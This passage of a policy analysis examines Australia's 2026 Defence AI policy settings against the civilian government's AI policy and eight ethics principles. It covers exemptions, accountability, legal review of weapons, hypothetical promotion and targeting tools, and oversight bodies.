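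For civilian agencies, the policy already covers any AI designed to use security classified information. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade is among the agencies that publish the mandatory transparency statement, which describes an agency's approach in general terms and need not identify sensitive systems. Secrecy is therefore a sound reason to keep Defence's register inside Defence, but a weaker reason to exempt the department from the mandatory statement and impact assessments.

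### The case against its breadth

When the policy was launched, Brookes observed in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the two exemptions excluded dozens of entities, including many likely to use AI for high-risk purposes. On this view, the policy is weakest where mistakes could do the most harm. High risk is a reason for strict rules, but not necessarily for these rules, as the missile example shows. The point is stronger for the parts of the Defence portfolio that make administrative decisions about people, where the civilian rules would fit with little change.

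Parliament's audit committee has proposed wider coverage, but without mentioning the Defence exemption. Brookes's *Govt AI use to go under the microscope* reported that the committee opened an inquiry after the national audit office found agencies using AI without governance frameworks. In February 2025 the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* called for a working group to consider mandatory AI rules "across the Commonwealth public sector", including a ban on using AI for surveillance of public sector staff. The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI to report each year on AI use across the federal government.

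Read literally, those words include Defence's civilian employees. The ban would address a fear raised by participants in the 2019 workshop that software could identify who wrote anonymous staff survey responses. Defence could reasonably answer that it has to monitor people with access to secrets more closely than most employers monitor their staff. That would justify an exception for security monitoring, but hardly one for identifying staff who make ordinary workplace complaints. The recommendation only asks a working group to consider such rules, and a government that accepted it could exempt Defence again.

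According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, ADM+S told the same inquiry that people may be unable to exercise their right to request information about an automated system when that information is missing or classified. ADM+S was discussing the public sector in general, but the point also applies to Defence. Ending the exemption would not declassify anything, but a compulsory statement might still tell a rejected recruit that Defence uses AI in hiring, so the recruit would know what to ask for.

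In its reply to a separate Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) called AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) makes a similar point about the armed forces, which can use AI for targeting, logistics, training or maintenance, each with its own risks. Exempting a whole portfolio treats all these uses alike. The article also finds that Defence's new policy fills the gap left by the exemption, which is the best answer to the charge that Defence has no rules. However, it finds that the policy gives little detail on implementation and monitoring.

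A narrower arrangement would have a precedent in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Digital and ICT Investment Oversight Framework*, which governs large technology projects. The framework covers Defence, but the agency and Defence apply it in a way that avoids duplicating Defence's own "established, comparable and effective" planning process. The AI policy gives civilian agencies a similar option. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, they may use an internal process instead of the standard assessment tool if that process includes all the tool's provisions and rates risks at least as high.

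The government could extend that option to Defence's administrative systems and leave weapons and intelligence exempt. Someone would then have to decide which systems count as administrative. Recruitment software would be easy to classify, but a program that schedules aircraft repairs in peacetime would be harder, because in a war it may determine which aircraft fly first.

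## Defence's own AI policy of 2026 compared with the eight principles

The Department of Defence released its policy settings in March 2026, and Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported on them on 19 March. The eleven-page document applies to the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. It also covers two intelligence bodies inside the department, the Defence Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate follows its own framework.

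The settings therefore cover less than the defence exemption. The Department of Veterans' Affairs, for instance, is not on Defence's list, so its only AI policy is still the voluntary promises it has made.

### What the settings require

The Department of Defence sets three requirements for every AI system it uses, from research to decommissioning. It must use AI lawfully, including under international humanitarian law and human rights law. It must follow five "values-based principles". It must also have controls in proportion to the risk, such as testing, training and reviews after an incident.

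Each system must also have an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for it at the current stage of its life cycle. If Defence buys software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, one official is accountable during the purchase and another once the software enters service. Before handing over, the first must document and accept the software's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the second. The handover must also be recorded. The first official remains accountable for earlier decisions, and either official may delegate tasks but remains accountable.

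This should make it harder to blame the operator for a fault that someone else accepted years earlier. However, the document's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who acquire and look after equipment. It doesn't explain how their accountability fits with that of a commander who relies on the software in battle. Defence's chief data officer and its AI strategist addressed commanders in an August 2026 podcast. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) summarises the podcast as an account of how commanders remain accountable for outcomes. That still leaves open what happens when a commander acts reasonably on a recommendation from software that an Accountable Officer should not have accepted.

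Staff must seek legal advice on AI in a weapon system "at the earliest opportunity" during study, development, acquisition or adoption. The lawyers then decide whether the system needs an Article 36 review and at which stage or stages. Early advice matters because a lawyer who first sees a weapon after Defence has paid for it has little chance of changing the design.

The Accountable Officer must also choose a suitable "control model", which describes how people and the AI interact and how people keep control while it operates. Examples include a person approving each action (a human "in the loop"), a person supervising and stepping in when necessary (a human "on the loop"), and machines working with other machines. The settings do not specify a minimum level of human control for any type of system, including weapons.

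### Are the five principles aligned with the eight?

Defence describes its principles as "informed by and aligned with" the 2024 government AI policy and the values of the 2019 framework. "Informed by" is easy to accept, since several of the headings overlap, but "aligned with" is more doubtful. Of the 2024 policy's main duties, Defence's policy matches only the one on accountable officials, though it goes further by requiring an accountable person for each system. It does not require public statements or outside reporting of high-risk uses.

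The settings also refer to an outdated version of the policy. Version 2.0, which requires agencies to check in-scope uses of AI against the eight principles, had been in force for three months when Defence released the settings. Defence's document has a 2025 copyright date, so the text may have been finished before the change. In December 2024, InnovationAus (2024) had already described Defence's responsible AI policy as one that "deviates from the rest of the public service", which seems more accurate.

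The table sets the eight principles, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources words them, against the nearest Defence principle.

| Civilian principle | Nearest Defence principle | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Human-centric | Staff must consider impacts on people; no duty to benefit them, and no mention of the environment |
| Human-centred values | Human-centric | Human rights come in through the lawfulness requirement; diversity and autonomy drop out |
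| Fairness | Bias and harm mitigation | Covers unintended bias that staff could reasonably anticipate; no duty of inclusion or consultation |
| Privacy protection and security | Reliable and secure | Security stays; privacy has no principle |
| Reliability and safety | Reliable and secure | Close match, with added provision for failure |
| Transparency and explainability | Explainable | People inside Defence can trace inputs to outputs; no duty to tell those affected |
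| Contestability | None | No process for challenging a use or outcome |
| Accountability | Accountable | More detailed inside Defence; no external review for individuals |

Defence promises to mitigate *unintended* bias and *unintentional* harm. A weapon is supposed to harm its target, and targeting software is supposed to treat combatants differently from civilians, so neither breaches the principle by working properly. The civilian text leaves open whether such systems would breach it. The April 2019 draft avoided this problem with the word "civilian", but Defence's wording is more useful because it still covers a weapon that hits the wrong people.

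The "human-centric" requirement is much weaker than it sounds. Staff must consider the "planned, likely and potential impact on humans", so they could comply by carefully considering a serious harm and then going ahead anyway.

Defence could reply that its lawfulness requirement covers much of what the five principles lack. Australian law already prohibits many forms of discrimination. Human rights treaties protect people from arbitrary interference with their privacy and entitle them to a remedy when a state violates their rights. The Department of Industry dropped legal compliance from its list in 2019. Defence has restored it and put it first, much as Access Now had wanted.

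That reply is good only up to a point. Defence had to obey the law anyway, so the requirement mainly means that staff must think about it earlier. People usually cannot enforce a treaty in an Australian court unless Parliament has written it into legislation. Changes to the Privacy Act will help a little from 10 December 2026, the date given in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). Organisations under the Act will have to explain in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. The Act covers federal departments, so this should apply to Defence's personnel software. But an officer will not learn from a general notice that software ranked her, or get a way to challenge the result.

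### A tool that recommends promotions

In a hypothetical case, software trained on past promotions ranks army captains for promotion to major and marks down anyone with a gap in service. A promotion board sees the ranking and makes the decision. It passes over a captain who took a year of parental leave.

Under the eight principles, a female officer affected by a decision should be able to find out that software played a part in it. She should have a timely way to challenge the result, and enough access to the information the software used for her challenge to be effective. The people running the software should have consulted officers like her and checked whether it disadvantages women. If the software significantly affects her rights, it should be open to external review.

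Under Defence's settings, an Accountable Officer must monitor the tool for unintended bias and report on how Defence corrects it. Traceability should let that officer discover that the gap in service lowered the captain's ranking. These protections are useful, and discrimination law also applies, but they all depend on someone inside Defence noticing the problem. The captain can use the ADF's ordinary complaints process, but she may not know she has anything to complain about, because the settings do not require anyone to tell her about the software.

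Nothing about the military task justifies this difference. Some service records are secret, and Defence could withhold those parts from her. But it could tell officers that it uses ranking software without helping an enemy. The Australian Federal Police already does something similar. Its public statement gives the general purposes for which it uses AI but withholds detailed uses that would expose sensitive capabilities, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026).

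### A tool that suggests targets

Software might combine drone video with intercepted phone signals and suggest, with a confidence score of 90 per cent, that a house is an enemy command post. If that score is accurate and commanders approve 50 such suggestions without further checks, about five strikes will hit the wrong building.

The eight principles offer little guidance on this tool. The wellbeing and contestability principles fit it as poorly as they fit any weapon. The reliability and accountability principles still apply, but neither sets a limit on how much expected harm to civilians a commander may accept.

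Defence's policy fits this case much better than the eight principles do. Its lawfulness requirement brings in the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The software must work reliably for "well-defined use cases", so good results in open desert would not alone justify using it in a crowded city. Afterwards, investigators should be able to trace which phone signal led to the suggestion.

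Still, the settings do not specify a maximum error rate or require evidence from a source other than the AI, which leaves these difficult decisions to someone else. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a similar case in which a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. An ally supplied the software, so the commander has to ask whether Australia's standard or the ally's applies. The article argues that Defence has published principles but no operational standard for this situation.

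Legal review may not settle the matter either. The duty to seek early advice applies to AI "in a weapon system", and a project team might argue that software that only makes suggestions is not part of one. That reading would be risky because Article 36 also covers new means and methods of warfare. An ally's review may not be enough, because the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I and instead review weapons under national policy (*Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Opinio Juris, 2026).

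The Cove also calls for a new review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. It describes the settings as a commitment to a review at acquisition, but their text already allows for reviews "throughout the technology life cycle". The text doesn't specify what would trigger a new review, so a team could replace the model after the first one and decide for itself that the change was too small to report.

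The military task justifies leaving out any right to challenge a strike beforehand, but not the lack of any process afterwards. Defence could investigate a family's complaint and pay compensation while keeping its sensors secret.

### Where the ideas came from

The settings end with a list of related documents, including the 2019 principles, the government AI policy and Defence's 2024 data strategy. The list does not include the DSTG method, but some of the method's ideas reappear in the settings. The lawfulness requirement resembles the method's law facet, traceability is now part of the "explainable" principle, and the layered controls resemble the method's nine-stage system of control.

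The similarities do not prove that the drafters used it, because the same ideas were common among Australia's allies. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI has principles called "human-centricity" and "bias and harm mitigation", nearly identical to two of Defence's headings. Defence also asks for "informed judgement and care", close to the NATO phrase quoted by The Cove, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Defence says the settings carry out Australia's commitments under a 2023 international declaration on military AI and two summit documents.

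The settings omit the method's practical tools, including the checklist, the risk matrix and the assurance plan for contractors to deliver. They also omit contestability and do not take up the workshop participants' request that Defence tell the public where it departs from civilian practice. Such an explanation would have been more informative than the word "aligned".

### The Australian Signals Directorate's framework

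The Australian Signals Directorate had its own principles three years earlier. In its framework of January 2023, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) commits to AI that is:

- lawful and appropriate
- designed to support human decision-making
- reliable and secure
- accurate and fair
- accountable, transparent and explainable

The Australian Signals Directorate uses AI to detect cyber attacks, pick out important messages from huge volumes of communications and analyse threats to Australian forces. Its web page *Ethical AI in ASD* still presented the same five principles in July 2026.

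Although the directorate is more secretive than Defence, its principles include two civilian ideas that Defence's five leave out. Its first principle mentions privacy, and its last mentions transparency. The privacy promise is to Australian citizens, whereas the directorate's main work is collecting foreign intelligence. The directorate also balances transparency against the need to protect sensitive work. Neither Defence nor the directorate has a principle on contestability or on benefiting society.

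The directorate is also more specific about oversight. An internal compliance committee checks its activities against the AI principles, and it sends the parliamentary intelligence committee an annual submission on its AI-based intelligence capabilities. It also commits to keeping people involved in significant or difficult decisions based on AI. But it had not yet developed many of the technical standards it mentioned in 2023, including those for accuracy and the monitoring of systems.

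### Who checks that Defence complies

The settings include no penalty for ignoring them. Within Defence, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which opened in 2024, is responsible for checking that they are followed. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*, the centre acts as a hub while other parts of Defence develop and deploy AI themselves. InnovationAus reported in December 2024 that the centre had a small permanent staff.

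The centre's functions include "developing mechanisms" to monitor compliance, so at least some of these did not exist when Defence wrote the settings. The centre is also supposed to accelerate Defence's use of AI. One office can do both, but its staff would sometimes have to delay projects they are also meant to promote. Accountable Officers must report on bias and harm, but the settings do not specify to whom or how often.

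Outside Defence, the settings rely on bodies that already existed:

- **Parliamentary committees** can hold inquiries and question officials. The joint committee on defence takes up matters that Parliament or a minister refers to it, or that arise from Defence's annual reports. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* shows that one of its subcommittees was already looking at military AI before Defence released the settings.
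- **The Auditor-General** can examine whether Defence follows its own rules and report to Parliament. This is probably the best route for administrative software, because an auditor can ask for records that nobody has published.
- **The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security** has the powers of a standing royal commission and began a preliminary inquiry into AI at the intelligence agencies in 2024. But the office oversees only those agencies, so it would have no say over the promotions tool.

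None of these bodies checks each system before Defence uses it. Defence also does not publish a list of its AI systems, which makes it harder for them to know what to look for. The captain in the example would do better to go to the Defence Force Ombudsman, who takes complaints from serving members but is not one of the bodies named in the settings.

The new national regulator, which Albanese announced on 10 November 2026, is unlikely to fill this gap. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the regulator's rules as safeguards for AI companies. They might apply to a firm that sells Defence an advanced model, but not to Defence's decision about how to use it.

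### Reactions since March 2026

The Conversation welcomed the commitment on weapons reviews, which few states have made, but called the document closer to "a statement of intent". The policy gives no details on how Defence will test AI, which is hard because systems can behave unpredictably in the field. By comparison, Britain has appointed responsible AI officers in each part of its defence ministry and published a progress report in 2025. The United States had an implementation strategy by 2022, though its January 2026 strategy shifted the emphasis to speed and lethality.

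Aina Turillazzi, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, argues that Australia need not slow its adoption of AI but must make sure the technology remains reliable in a crisis. An article based on her brief, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), contrasts the weak rules with the roughly A$425 billion that the government plans to invest in military capability by 2035–36. It warns that operators under pressure tend to defer to a machine, confirming its recommendation instead of weighing the evidence. It proposes points at which a system must wait for human review, and audits of high-stakes decisions made with AI. The article wrongly treats Article 36, which concerns weapons reviews, as the source of a duty to use informed human judgement in targeting, but its practical concern does not depend on this claim.

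The article on electronic warfare in The Strategist, by an author whose company develops such systems, makes the opposite complaint, objecting to the rules on traceability and personal accountability. Some jammers learn in the field how to respond to new signals, and even their developers cannot trace each response through the model. Officials who are personally accountable for such a system may decide it is safer not to buy it. The author would judge officials by how well they tested and supervised the system, as the military judges soldiers by whether they acted reasonably.

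That is a sensible proposal for a jammer, whose effects are reversible, and the author accepts the stricter standard for lethal weapons. The problem may also be smaller than the article suggests, because Defence has not defined "traceable". A learning system can comply if the term means recording which signal arrived and what the jammer did, but probably no modern AI system can if it means explaining every step inside the model. Defence needs to publish the missing guidance, both for those who think the settings are too vague and for those who think they are too strict.

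In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published in a special issue of the army's own journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices" on a battlefield full of sensors and data. They reject the idea that strategic pressure excuses Australia from addressing questions of safety and law. The issue also includes articles on procurement, testing and Article 36 reviews.

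Campaign groups and Parliament appear to have said less about the settings themselves. The larger campaign is for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which 42 states supported in a joint statement in September 2025. The Cove notes that Australia was not among them. The settings do not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

Defence does not seem to have answered its critics point by point. In April 2026, its web page on AI listed only the policy settings as a resource, with no rules for carrying them out. An article in The Cove later reported that Defence was still reviewing its military doctrine, including its publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict. The article suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime, such as having the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before a commander authorises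 a strike.
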